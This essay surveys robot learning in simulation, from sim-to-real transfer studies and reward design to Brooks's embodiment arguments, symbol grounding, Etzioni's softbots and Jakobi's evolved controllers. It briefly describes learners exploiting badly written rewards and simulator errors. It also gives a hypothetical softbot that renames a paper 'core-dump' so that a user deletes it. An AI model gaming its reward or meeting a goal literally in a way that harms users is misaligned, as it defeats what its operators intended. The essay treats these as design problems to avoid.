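# Simulation, physical robots and general intelligence: can AI learn everything it needs in simulated worlds?

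## What is being asked, and how a robot learns

Robot learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which machines learn physical skills from experience instead of repeating motions an engineer has programmed. Much of that experience now comes from simulators, programs that compute what a robot would sense next, given the current state of its surroundings and the action it takes. Since the 1980s, when the roboticist Rodney Brooks began to argue that intelligence has to grow out of acting in the real world, researchers have disagreed about how much machines can learn from simulated experience. The disagreement covers two questions that are easily confused. The first is an engineering question about whether a robot can learn a skill in a simulator, and the second is a question about minds, whether general intelligence needs a body.

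The first question is the engineering one. In *Video2Policy*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 100 internet videos of people lifting things, rebuilt the objects in a simulator and had a simulated arm practise lifting them. They used the successful lifts to train one general lifting policy. A policy is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into what it does. The policy succeeded 72% of the time on ten new objects in the simulator, but only 47% of the time on a real arm. The real arm succeeded in half of its attempts with a computer mouse, half with a piece of bread and 40% with a cup. The team blames the cup's slipperiness. The bread was easier to lift than the cup, even though it was soft and the simulated training had included no bread, probably because it offers a large surface to grip.

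Roboticists call this step sim-to-real transfer, or zero-shot transfer when the policy gets no further training on data from the real robot. The reality gap is the difference between how the simulator behaves or looks and how the real world does. The drop from 72% to 47% is only a rough measure of that gap, because the three real objects were different from the ten simulated ones.

### Three claims

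Is 40% on a real cup a good result? That depends on which of these claims one had in mind:

a) A robot can learn a given physical skill, such as lifting a cup, in simulation alone.

b) General intelligence can arise in a learner that never has physical contact with the world.

c) A mixture of simulated and real experience does better than either by itself.

The evidence for (a) covers one skill at a time. In *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026), an arm policy trained only in simulation used a geometric description of the scene and succeeded in 21 of 24 real trials. *Fetch My Beer* (2026) reports zero-shot transfer for an arm that carries liquid. Both results support (a) for those tasks, but they don't show whether simulated training would work as well for folding a shirt. They also have no bearing on (b), because a policy for one skill, such as carrying liquid, can do nothing else.

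The same holds in the other direction. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) points to programs that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without a body. How much that counts towards general intelligence is debatable, but a robot's trouble with slippery cups does not make it count for less. One can also consistently reject (b) while relying heavily on (a). Akshara Rai, a research scientist at Meta, told Freethink in *Does AI need a “body” to become truly intelligent?* that "AI systems that lack a physical embodiment can never be truly intelligent." Meta also built AI Habitat, a simulator in which virtual robots practise in scanned homes before anyone builds or risks a real one.

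Testing (c) requires a different experiment, which compares how well a real robot performs after training on simulated data only, on real data only, and on both. *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (2025) covers the mixed case, with tasks that include lifting a mug by its rim. Even if the mixture gives the best results, claim (a) could still be true, because the simulated training might have produced a usable skill that real data merely made more reliable.

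The word "alone" in (a) normally means that all of the policy's own practice took place in the simulator, but engineers can still measure the real world as much as they like. Ye and colleagues' simulated objects came from videos of real hands, and a person marked the target object in the real arm's first camera image. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in simulation, but they set the noise on its simulated sensors from measurements on the real machine.

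### One step of a simulator

*MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) describes a task simple enough to follow step by step, in which a robot arm has to pick up a 2 × 2 × 3 cm block.

The *state* is everything the simulator tracks, such as the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the block. The policy receives only an *observation*, in this case a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels from one camera. From the image it computes an *action* of three numbers between −1 and 1. One moves the gripper sideways, one moves it up or down, and the last closes the jaws if it is below zero and opens them otherwise. The simulator then computes the physics of the next 50 milliseconds and returns a new state, a new image and a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened. In symbols, the policy π picks aₜ = π(oₜ) and the simulator computes sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). Training changes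 π but not f.

The reward in this task increases as the gripper nears the block and the block nears its target height, with a bonus for lifting the block. The arm gets reward only for progress beyond its best point so far. Otherwise, it could collect reward indefinitely by hovering beside the block.

Training took ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. At about 15,600 steps a second, that is some nine million steps, or more than five days of continuous arm movement. The policy then lifted the real block in 12 trials out of 12. This is a small sample, since a policy with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. The team had also made the task easy by confining the gripper to a single vertical plane, laying white tape on the table to help the policy judge its position, and setting the simulator to ignore every collision except those between fingers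 and block. Ye and colleagues set a harder task, with objects of many shapes that were new to the policy, so the two success rates do not contradict each other.

### Imitation, and trial and error

In imitation learning, the policy copies demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the task done correctly. For *SIME* (2025), people steered a real arm through 50 demonstrations of putting a red plastic cup inside a metal one. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as ordinary supervised learning. The data are pairs of situations and actions, and training adjusts the policy until its action in each situation matches the demonstrator's. It does this by minimising −Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ), which makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that a low error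 on the recorded data does not guarantee success, because once the policy acts for itself, success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations it reaches. If all 50 cup demonstrations show a well-centred grip and the gripper arrives two centimetres off, the data contain no example of how to recover.

Reinforcement learning does not need a demonstrator. The policy tries actions, partly at random, and training makes the actions that led to a higher total reward more likely next time. Someone still has to write the reward, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that this is hard and that a learner can exploit a badly chosen reward in unintended ways. Ye and colleagues had a language model write eight candidate reward functions per round, trained a policy on each, and used the best as the starting point for the next round. The textbook also warns that exploration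 can be costly or unsafe on a physical machine. According to *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025), researchers commonly run the trials in simulation first so that they can get enough of them. Simulation is not always required, however. *LeRobot* (2026) describes methods that reach near-perfect success on difficult manipulation tasks after one or two hours of trial and error on a real robot, with a person stepping in to correct it.

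The two approaches work well together. Reinforcement learning produced a separate policy for each of the 100 simulated scenes, and behavioural cloning then used 20,000 of those policies' successful lifts to train the single lifting policy that was tried on the real cup.

### Hours and breakage

A real robot gets at most 24 hours of experience a day, and in practice less, because someone has to reset the objects between attempts. Zakka and colleagues' simulated block-lifting run went at about 780 times real time, so a year of arm movement would take around eleven hours. Freethink reports a similar speed for a running robot at MIT, which got 100 days of simulated practice in three hours.

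Part of this speed comes from running one robot faster than real time, but most of it comes from running many copies at once. The household benchmark *BiGym 2.0* (2026) runs a single simulated humanoid at 7 to 11 times real time, or 4 to 6 times if the simulator also draws its camera images. In *Isaac Lab* (2025), the chipmaker NVIDIA reports over 900,000 frames a second on a grasp-and-lift task, spread over 16,384 copies and eight processors, so each copy advances by only about 55 frames a second. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues had already used thousands of simulated robots on one graphics card to train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in twenty. The policies then ran on the real robot.

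These figures make simulators look somewhat faster than they generally are, because most are for rigid objects. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robots, reaches 2.03 million steps a second when the task is balancing a pole on a cart, but only 8,860 when it is pushing a soft body.

An untrained policy running on a real arm can also wreck the arm or hurt a bystander, whereas after the same mistake in a simulator, the simulation only has to be reset. NVIDIA adds that real recordings contain mostly normal conditions, so they rarely include the events for which a robot most needs practice, such as a high-speed collision or a failing motor.

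### Physics engines, game worlds and world models

People use "simulation" to mean at least three different things, and whether an hour in a simulator is as useful as an hour on a robot depends on what produced the simulation.

A physics engine is a program in which people have written down the equations of motion, contact and friction. Most of the experiments above use MuJoCo or NVIDIA's PhysX. A physics engine is inaccurate where its equations omit something or where someone has guessed a constant badly.

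Game worlds are also hand-written, but their rules are designed for play. *Factoriax* (2026), for example, is a game world for reinforcement learning modelled on Factorio, a video game about building automated factories. An agent could learn a lot about long-range planning there, but nothing about how hard to squeeze a cup. Results from games therefore tend to be relevant to (b) and seldom to (a).

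A world model is a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict what follows an action, which makes it a learned simulator. It learns effects such as friction from the recordings, without anyone programming them in, and its predictions become unreliable where there are few recordings. If the recordings came from real robots, a policy that practises inside the world model has had indirect contact with the physical world, and it is debatable whether that still counts as simulation alone. The distinction between world models and physics engines is not sharp either. Rudin and colleagues found their robot's springy motors too hard to describe with equations, so they modelled them with a small neural network and left the rest of the physics engine unchanged.

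Training a language model on text is none of these. The model predicts the next word of a document, and training compares that prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters slightly. The model's outputs don't change the text it receives next, so there is no action in the sense above and no state for an action to alter. A language model with general abilities would therefore be evidence for (b), but it wouldn't show that simulators are good enough for anything. Once a language model runs code or browses the web, its outputs do have consequences, but the web is a real digital environment rather than a simulation.

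### Grounding and embodiment

Arguments over (b) rely heavily on two further terms, grounding and embodiment. Grounding is a link between a system's internal symbols or representations and the things they are about. Embodiment is having a physical body that senses and acts in the world. The standard illustration of missing grounding comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each word is defined only by other words, so the learner never connects any of them to a thing. A body seems the obvious way to make that connection.

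Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for connecting a model's words to things in the world. Their example of a body that doesn't help is SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps and a robot carries them out. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so any link between the model's word "apple" and apples existed before the robot was connected. The body might well have contributed if the robot's results had gone back into training, as they do in some later systems.

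The opposite case, grounding without a body, is more contentious. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because their words connect to it through a chain of other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière think text can give a language model the same kind of connection, and that later training which rewards true statements gives its internal states the function of tracking facts. Whether a model's words are grounded depends largely on which of the five senses of "grounding" they distinguish is meant. If a grounded word must be tied to sights and movements stored in the same system, a learner without senses fails by definition. They reply that such ties only connect one internal representation to another, and don't explain how either connects to the world.

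Ma and Narayanan base their case for (b) on this separation. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that a digital agent could have all four without a body, although all except prediction require grounding. They imagine a language model that earns money online by selling code, with a human to help with things like bank transfers. Their definition is the weak point, because it leaves out physical intuition. They accept that a body may be the only practical way to acquire this intuition, and they expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied form.

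*On the Computational Modeling of Meaning* (2023) argues, to the contrary, that virtual agents may be a useful stepping stone, but that language gets its meaning in the world people share, and that to learn it a machine needs a robot body that can act in that world. This counts against (b) only if the files, prices and messages that Ma and Narayanan's agent would work with fall outside the shared world, and it is not obvious that they do.

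## The argument that intelligence needs a body, 1986 to 1993

The modern case for a robot body began with Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT. In the early 1980s he had worked on the kind of AI he later attacked, writing programs that planned and reasoned with symbols. *Intelligence without Representation* (Jordanous, 2020), a history that shares its title with one of Brooks's papers, quotes him on why he changed his mind. An insect flies and finds its way with about a hundred thousand neurons, and he could not believe that it was doing complicated symbolic mathematics.

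### Robots that planned inside a model

The best-known robot in the older style was Shakey, from the late 1960s. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks describes how Shakey and two similar robots worked. Each robot sensed its surroundings and built a geometric model of them, a planning program found a path through the model, and the robot tried to follow it. The researchers had specially prepared the rooms, and almost nothing in them moved. In some of Shakey's experiments a person would secretly shift a block, usually once in a run of many hours. The robots were still extremely slow, and they spent most of their computing time on perception and building the model. Another of the three, the Stanford Cart, lost track of its position because the shadows moved with the sun.

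Once planning took place inside a model, other researchers could study it without a robot, or even data from one, by writing the model themselves. In a classic exercise, a monkey has to reach some bananas, and the programmer describes the room in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what. Brooks objects in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that a different task, such as deciding whether the bananas are rotten, might need quite a different description. The programmer has already picked out the facts that matter, which is a large part of the problem.

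### Genghis, layer by layer

In 1986 Brooks proposed building a robot's controller in layers, each of which connects sensors to motors by itself. He called this the subsumption architecture. His first robot, Allen, had three layers. The lowest kept it away from obstacles, the next chose a random heading every ten seconds or so, and the top one steered towards distant places. The higher layers could override the lower ones, but obstacle avoidance kept running, so Allen did not bump into people while it wandered.

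Genghis, a six-legged robot 35 cm long and weighing about a kilogram, had eight layers. Each leg had one motor to swing it back and forth and another to lift it. Brooks explains the controller in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (1989). It is a network of 57 augmented finite state machines, which are very small programs with a few stored numbers and a timer, and they send each other short messages. One program can block another's message or replace it. The block lasts only two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds, so a program keeps control only for as long as it keeps sending. Brooks added the layers in this order:

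1. The robot stands up. Two programs per leg hold the leg's motors at fixed positions.
2. It walks. One program shared by all six legs decides which to lift, for example three at a time every 1.2 seconds. A raised leg swings forward by reflex and then comes down. Another shared program adds up the swing angles of all the legs and keeps pushing the total back towards zero, so when some legs swing forward, the legs on the ground swing backward and the body moves ahead.
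3. It gives way to bumps. If the load on a leg rises too far as the foot comes down, the leg backs off.
4. It steps higher after a leg has met resistance on its way forward.
5. Two whiskers detect obstacles in front, and the front legs step higher before they hit anything.
6. When the body tips steeply forward or backward, two programs switch off the reflex that gives way to bumps.
7. It stands still unless its infrared sensors pick up movement nearby.
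8. It turns towards the movement, because one program shortens the backward swing of the legs on that side. This is enough for Genghis to follow a person who walks slowly.

The sixth layer corrected a fault in the third, which made the legs give way to bumps. When Genghis tipped forward, its front legs carried more weight, so they gave way and it tipped further. On a test course with a single obstacle 5 cm high, Brooks found that the third layer reduced the variation in pitch by 35% compared with blind walking, and that adding the sixth increased the reduction to 47%. To build the sixth layer, he added two programs without changing the existing ones.

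The network doesn't store a map, the robot's position or a description of a person. This is good evidence that a machine can walk over uneven ground and follow someone without a central model of the world. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence. Genghis learned nothing, since Brooks designed every layer, and a flat floor with one obstacle is a fairly easy world. In 1990 Brooks still listed getting more than about a dozen behaviours to work together as an unsolved problem.

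Another of the MIT robots, Herbert, better illustrates what he meant by "the world is its own best model". Herbert wandered into offices and collected empty drink cans from desks. The part of the controller that found cans steered the robot until its arm lined up with the can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to move when sensors showed that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert would therefore also take a can that someone handed to it, although nobody had planned for that. A robot working from a stored model would have needed to update the model before taking the can.

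Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that a startling amount of intelligent activity can go on without reasoning, but argued that there are limits to what a creature can do without concepts. Brooks's own robots lend this some support. One of his later robots, Toto, built a map of landmarks so that it could find its way back to places it had visited. The map was a representation, even though it was not stored centrally. Each landmark had its own small group of programs, linked to those of neighbouring landmarks. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks counts representations, plans and goals among the things his approach had demonstrated. Jordanous quotes him complaining that critics thought he rejected all representations, when he had rejected only the traditional kind.

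### The argument and its use of evolution

Brooks's argument goes roughly like this:

- Perceiving and moving about in a changing world is the hard part of intelligence. Reasoning and language are fairly simple to add afterwards.
- The history of life supports this, because evolution spent most of its time on the hard part.
- Researchers who write a simplified world for their program do the hard part themselves, and can easily deceive themselves about how much the program is doing.
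- A robot in the real world allows no such short cut, since all its knowledge has to come through its sensors.
- Therefore researchers should build intelligence from the bottom up, in robots, and no system can be intelligent unless its representations are grounded in the physical world.

The conclusion contains both advice about research and a claim about minds, and the premises support the advice much better than they support the claim.

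Brooks bases the evolutionary premise on a timeline that puts the first cells at 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish at 550 million, humans in roughly their present form at 2.5 million, and writing at less than 5,000. About 84% of the time since the first cells passed before the first fish, and much of that time went into developing things robots don't need, such as photosynthesis. The last 550 million years support his case better, because animals could see and move for nearly all of that time, but writing existed for almost none of it. But how long an ability took to evolve is only a rough guide to how hard it is to engineer. Brooks warns in *Intelligence Without Reason* that evolved designs were patched together and that evolution's solutions may be "terribly suboptimal".

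He also considers another explanation for the same dates, that progress may have sped up because evolution had discovered symbols. In that case, AI researchers could skip the slow part and begin with symbols. He answers that mobile robots which relied on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. That was a fair point about mobile robots, but it doesn't show how well a system that never has to move could do with symbols.

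The premise about difficulty has better support from computing. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) made the observation now known as Moravec's paradox, that it is comparatively easy to get a computer to perform like an adult at draughts or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His essay *The Universal Robot* describes how groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Their reasoning programs did their jobs about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. The usual explanation is that seeing and walking feel effortless because evolution has been refining them for so long. Neuron counts also support the premise. According to Moravec's essay *Robots That Rove*, imaging vision alone takes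 about a billion neurons, a thousand times as many as the smartest insects have.

Moravec's paradox supports Brooks less than it seems to, because the difficulty of perception doesn't show that a reasoning machine needs it. The programs in Moravec's example reasoned tolerably well before they had eyes or hands, whereas Brooks recommends starting with perception and action. Brooks could reply that they reasoned only about narrow problems that people had already put into symbols. This is a good reply where the programs of 1970 are concerned, but it leaves open what a more capable program could do.

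The disembodied approach to AI had practical origins. Brooks recounts that Alan Turing, in a paper from the late 1940s, thought a machine might need a body to learn languages, but judged that language learning depended too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible. Turing therefore recommended games and codebreaking, which need little contact with the outside world.

### Harnad's dictionary

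Harnad's 1990 argument is about meaning rather than difficulty. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* describes two versions of trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. In the first, the learner already speaks English. This is difficult, but codebreakers have done something similar with ancient languages, because they already had a language and knew what sorts of things the world contains. In the second, the learner has no first language. Harnad thinks this version is impossible, and he argues that it is closer to the position of a program that only manipulates symbols.

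Harnad's remedy starts with iconic representations, which are internal copies of what reaches the sense organs, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. A system can use these copies to judge how alike two sights are, but not to identify horses, because the images of horses blend gradually into those of mules and donkeys. To identify horses, it needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish them from things they might be confused with. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn these features from examples, with feedback about the right name. The word "horse" is then grounded, and so is "stripes" if the system learns it in the same way. "Zebra" can be defined as a horse with stripes, which grounds it through those two words. Someone who had seen horses and stripes but never a zebra could use this definition to recognise one at first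 sight.

Grounding words this way may not require much of a body. A camera and a teacher who supplies the names would seem to be enough to learn "horse". Harnad's list of human abilities that a theory must explain includes manipulating objects, but his mechanism for grounding a word relies mostly on sensing. And because new words can be defined using words that are already grounded, a system may need direct contact with only some of the things it can talk about. Harnad and Brooks agree that intelligence has to be built up from the senses, but they disagree about symbols. Harnad wants to keep them and ground them in the senses, while Brooks found that his robots hardly needed them.

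A more pessimistic argument, made by the philosopher John Searle in 1980, would rule out understanding in robots as well as in computers. Searle imagined himself in a room, following a program's rules by hand and returning correct Chinese answers without understanding any Chinese. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) explains that, on this view, cameras and microphones would not help because they only give the program more symbols, or "just more Chinese". Anyone who uses the grounding problem to argue for a body therefore has to follow Harnad and reject that part of Searle's argument. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Searle's criticism also covers neural networks, while Harnad aimed only at symbolic programs and was hopeful of a solution. Language models have since become the main test of how far Harnad's worry extends.

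### The kitten experiment

Harnad's remedy gives a reason for a learner to have sensors. The usual evidence that it also has to move itself is a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised kittens in the dark and put them, two at a time, into a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk, and it pulled the other along through a mechanical linkage, so that both saw much the same things. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass surface over a shallow drop on one side and a deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but the kittens that had been pulled showed no sign that they could.

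Hein and colleagues later tested both conditions in each kitten, which saw with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode. Afterwards, the kittens passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed it with the other. This makes it unlikely that the passengers in the original experiment were simply too timid to move. The damage was also not permanent. In another follow-up, former passengers that were allowed to walk learned to stretch their legs towards an approaching surface, a simple visual skill, though this took them more hours than it took kittens that had always walked.

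Other groups had trouble repeating the 1963 result. In 1988, Walk and colleagues suspected that the kittens carried as passengers had been bored. They worked with kittens that could not walk, letting some watch toy cars race around a track and others drive a small cart by lifting their heads. The kittens that paid more attention to their surroundings learned to judge depth even though they had not walked. Walking may therefore help mainly because it makes an animal look at its surroundings.

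Even if we take the original result at face value, it does not show that a learner needs a body, because both kittens had one. The passenger lacked control over what it saw next. An agent in a simulator has that control, but a network that learns from recorded video does not. The experiment therefore supports interactive training, but does not favour real interaction over simulated interaction. Also, a kitten's visual system is still developing in the first weeks of life, and a finding about what that system needs may not carry over to an artificial network that learns differently.

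### Etzioni's software robots

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with Brooks that AI should study complete agents in real environments. But he argued in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993) that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for this, because an operating system or a database is also a real environment. Instead of robots, he proposed "softbots", programs that act by issuing commands and sense by reading the results.

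His group had already built one for the UNIX operating system, called Rodney. In *Building Softbots for UNIX*, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal describe the kind of task it could do, such as compressing, at midnight, every file over 10 megabytes that nobody has changed for more than a week. Rodney acts through commands that move or compress files, and senses through commands that list files or report the current directory. UNIX is too large for the program to have a complete description of it, and its stored facts go out of date as people log in and rename or delete files. Rodney therefore marks each fact as true, false or unknown, and alternates between planning and checking the system.

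The group ran into a problem that shows how a program can do damage in such a world. Suppose a user asks for the file named "core-dump", intending to delete it. A planner that only tries to produce a file with that name could rename a research paper "core-dump", and the user would then delete the paper. The designers had to distinguish between goals the program may achieve by changing the world and goals it has to achieve by finding something out. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a later version that worked on the internet. It acted through file transfer and email and sensed through several search services, so a user could ask it to send memos to "Mitchell at CMU".

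Etzioni argues convincingly that a real environment need not be physical. Brooks's advice to consult the world instead of a stored model works as well in UNIX, where a program can list a directory again instead of relying on last week's list, which may be out of date. Etzioni is less convincing when he says software has the advantage of letting researchers avoid noisy sensors and the difficulty of representing liquids and shapes. He calls these problems "thorny but peripheral", but whether they are peripheral is the very point he and Brooks dispute. His group had also written symbolic descriptions of more than forty UNIX commands by hand, which is the practice Brooks criticized. Unlike in the monkey and bananas example, though, a wrong description produces an error when the program runs the command.

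"Neither necessary nor sufficient" is a claim only about what researchers need in order to study agents. Neither a program that compresses old files nor a robot that follows people shows whether general intelligence can arise without a body.

### Did Brooks show that a body is necessary?

Brooks describes his robots as having two separate properties. They are *situated*, meaning they deal with the world as it currently is rather than with an abstract description, and *embodied*, meaning they have bodies through which they experience the world directly. The Rodney softbot is situated but not embodied, so we can use it to check which of his arguments depend on a body.

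Most of these arguments don't require a body. The warning about self-deception applies to any environment that researchers have simplified to suit their program, and an operating system that other people use every day avoids this problem about as well as an office does. Genghis and Herbert show that a machine can do without a central model when it can sense its surroundings often enough, and this is also true of a softbot. Only the premise that perception and movement come first is specifically about bodies, and it rests on the evolutionary dates and on how well robots perform robot tasks.

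Brooks showed that his opponents' worlds were too easy, and that results from them were little guide to how a program would perform anywhere else. He did not show that intelligence requires a body, and he was fairly open about this. In 1990 he described his grounding hypothesis as an empirical one that evidence would have to decide. He also wrote that both camps were relying on hope, because his opponents had sophisticated reasoning in impoverished worlds, his own camp had simple tasks in rich ones, and neither knew whether its ideas would generalise.

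The warning about self-deception applies more to simulators than to softbots, because the people who write a simulator choose what to put in it. Brooks discussed that problem in a 1992 paper on simulated robots.

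## What simulators leave out, 1991 to 2000

Around 1990, researchers began to breed robot controllers by artificial evolution. A computer makes a population of random controllers, scores each one on a task, and builds the next generation from altered copies of the best. This takes thousands of trials, more than a real robot can easily complete, so most would have to take place in a simulator. Brooks (1991) wanted to evolve programs for his own robots this way, and the first part of *Artificial Life and Real Robots* is about what was likely to go wrong. He presented the paper in Paris in December 1991, and it appeared in print in 1992.

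### Sonar, carpets and deadlocks

A simple simulator gives the robot the true distance to the nearest wall. A real robot with sonar sends out a sound pulse and times the echo. If the pulse hits a smooth wall at a shallow angle, most of the sound glances off, and the echo that comes back may have bounced off something else on the way. The robot then reads far too long a distance. Brooks wrote that sensors give a fuzzy approximation at best, and that "often they return something completely different" from what they are apparently measuring. Adding a small random error to the true distance does not reproduce this, because the sonar tends to make the same large error whenever the robot stands at that angle.

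Motors are unpredictable too. The same command can move a robot by different amounts, because wheels slip and carpet fibres that lie in one direction push the robot slightly to one side. If a program estimates the robot's position by counting wheel turns, the error in that estimate gradually grows.

Brooks concluded that there was "a real danger (in fact, a near certainty)" that programs which worked on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. He also worried that people would spend their time on problems that only simulated robots have. For example, two identical simulated robots that meet head-on in a corridor can deadlock, with both moving to the same side, backing off by the same amount and trying again forever. A programmer might write elaborate code to prevent this. Real-world noise makes the task easier, because two real robots never have quite the same sensors or wheels,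 so one soon moves slightly before the other and the deadlock ends.

In *From Simulation to Real Robots with Predictable Results*, Balakirsky, Carpin and colleagues credit Brooks with the saying "Simulation is doomed to succeed" and report that many robotics developers agree with it. The saying sums up his warning about self-deception.

The early evidence for a "near certainty" was mixed. *Noise and The Reality Gap*, a 1995 paper by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey at the University of Sussex, reviews several attempts to move controllers from simulation to real robots. One group used a very crude model of a Lego robot, and its evolved controllers behaved quite differently on the real one. Another group's controllers transferred badly at first, but worked after a few more generations of evolution on the real robot. A third group used a manufacturer's simulator for a larger robot and got behaviour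 that was nearly as successful in reality. So a program developed in simulation could work on a real robot, and the question was what the simulator needed to include.

### Too little noise and too much

Jakobi and his two colleagues tested this on the Khepera, a cylindrical robot 5.8 cm across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. They measured how its sensors and motors behaved, fitted equations to the measurements, and evolved small neural networks in the resulting simulator. One task was to cover as much ground as possible without hitting anything, and the other was to drive towards a desk lamp. For each task they did five evolutionary runs without noise, five with as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, and five with double that. They then ran the 30 evolved networks on the real Khepera and scored how closely each one's behaviour matched its behaviour in simulation.

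| Average match with simulation, out of 10 | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers scored the controllers by their own judgement, and each number in the table is based on five controllers, so small differences don't mean much. The individual failures are more informative.

In the simulator, one controller from the runs without noise always turned exactly 90 degrees. It went round the room forever without a collision, because the simulated robot reacted identically whenever it was in the same situation. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off its circuit, and it ran into things because the network did not use the sensors on one side.

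The double-noise failure is stranger, because the controller had evolved to rely on extra noise that the real robot lacked. It used one light sensor on each side of the robot, and each sensor drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp exactly, both sensors were only just lit, too weakly for the network to respond to both at once. In the simulator, the extra noise pushed both readings over the threshold every so often, and the robot moved forward. The real robot had less noise, so this rarely happened. Instead, it jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp, and occasionally backed into the rear wall.

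This controller scored 2 out of 10. Without it, the double-noise average for light seeking rises from 5.4 to about 6.3, which is better than the average with no noise. The Sussex samples are too small to show whether too little noise or too much is worse, but they do show that a simulator can be wrong in either direction and that evolution will find controllers that depend on the error.

The Sussex group did not regard the result as a general refutation of Brooks. They suspected his remarks came from experience with rather different machines, and they thought the Khepera was far easier to simulate than most robots. They still expected to need evolution on real hardware for more complicated cases.

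### Jakobi's minimal simulations

A careful simulator takes a long time to build and can run slowly. In 1996 the roboticists Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff argued that as robots became more complex, simulators accurate enough for reliable transfer would take so much time that evolving on the real robot would be no slower. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, replied that a simulator can be inaccurate about most things as long as it is right about what the controller uses.

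He divided the contents of a simulator into two parts. The *base set* consists of the interactions between robot and world that the behaviour needs, such as how the wheels respond to a motor command. Everything else is an *implementation aspect*, something the programmer had to put in to make the simulated world complete but which has no reliable counterpart in reality. His method has three steps:

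1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the task, and model it roughly.
2. Change every implementation aspect at random from one trial to the next, by so much that a controller which relies on any of them will score badly in some trials.
3. Change the base set slightly from trial to trial as well, so that a controller has to tolerate errors in the model.

It matters that the changes come between trials. The jittering light-seeker had plenty of noise within each trial, but the amount was the same every time, so a controller could evolve to depend on it. If the amount varies between trials, a controller that needs a lot of noise will fail in trials with little.

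Jakobi's first test was a memory task for the Khepera. The robot drives down a corridor, passes a light on its left or right, and at a T-junction has to turn towards the side the light was on. His simulator replaced the T-junction with two separate straight corridors. After the virtual robot had driven a certain distance down the first, the program turned it 90 degrees and put it in the middle of the second. This reproduced the wall in front of the robot correctly, but put a wall behind it where a real junction has an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall random in every trial, and evolution produced controllers that ignored them. The whole simulator consisted of about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers.

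Four hours of computing gave the equivalent of 17 months of robot time. The evolved controller then turned the correct way in all 60 real trials. Twenty of those were in a corridor 11 cm wide, although the simulated corridors were never narrower than 13 cm.

In the harder test, a robot with a camera hung from a gantry and had to move towards a white triangle and ignore a white square, in a black arena under lamps that flashed at different rates. Jakobi's colleagues had earlier evolved controllers for this task on the real gantry, which took about 36 hours. The controllers were about 80% reliable under carefully controlled lighting but failed completely under the flashing lamps.

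Jakobi modelled only one fact about vision and left the lamps out of his simulation. Whatever the lamps did, a camera pixel pointing at a black wall nearly always gave a brightness between 0 and 13, and a pixel pointing at a white shape gave 14 or 15. The exact value within each range was an implementation aspect, so he switched at random between three ways of choosing it: changing it over time, changing it as the robot turned, and keeping it fixed for the whole trial. Pixels pointing at the floor or ceiling could take any value. He also shifted the corners of the shapes by up to 5 cm and varied the robot's momentum, because the real gantry had a warped mirror and loose drive belts.

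The controller reached the triangle in 98 trials out of 100 when it was on the right, and in 97 out of 100 when it was on the left. In one of the failures, Jakobi was blocking the light. This is a very good result for a simulator with so little in it, but the comparison with the controllers evolved on the real gantry isn't entirely fair. The simulated run amounted to more than three years of robot time, compared with 36 hours on the gantry, and Jakobi had to change the design of the network because the original kind never evolved to perform reliably in his simulator.

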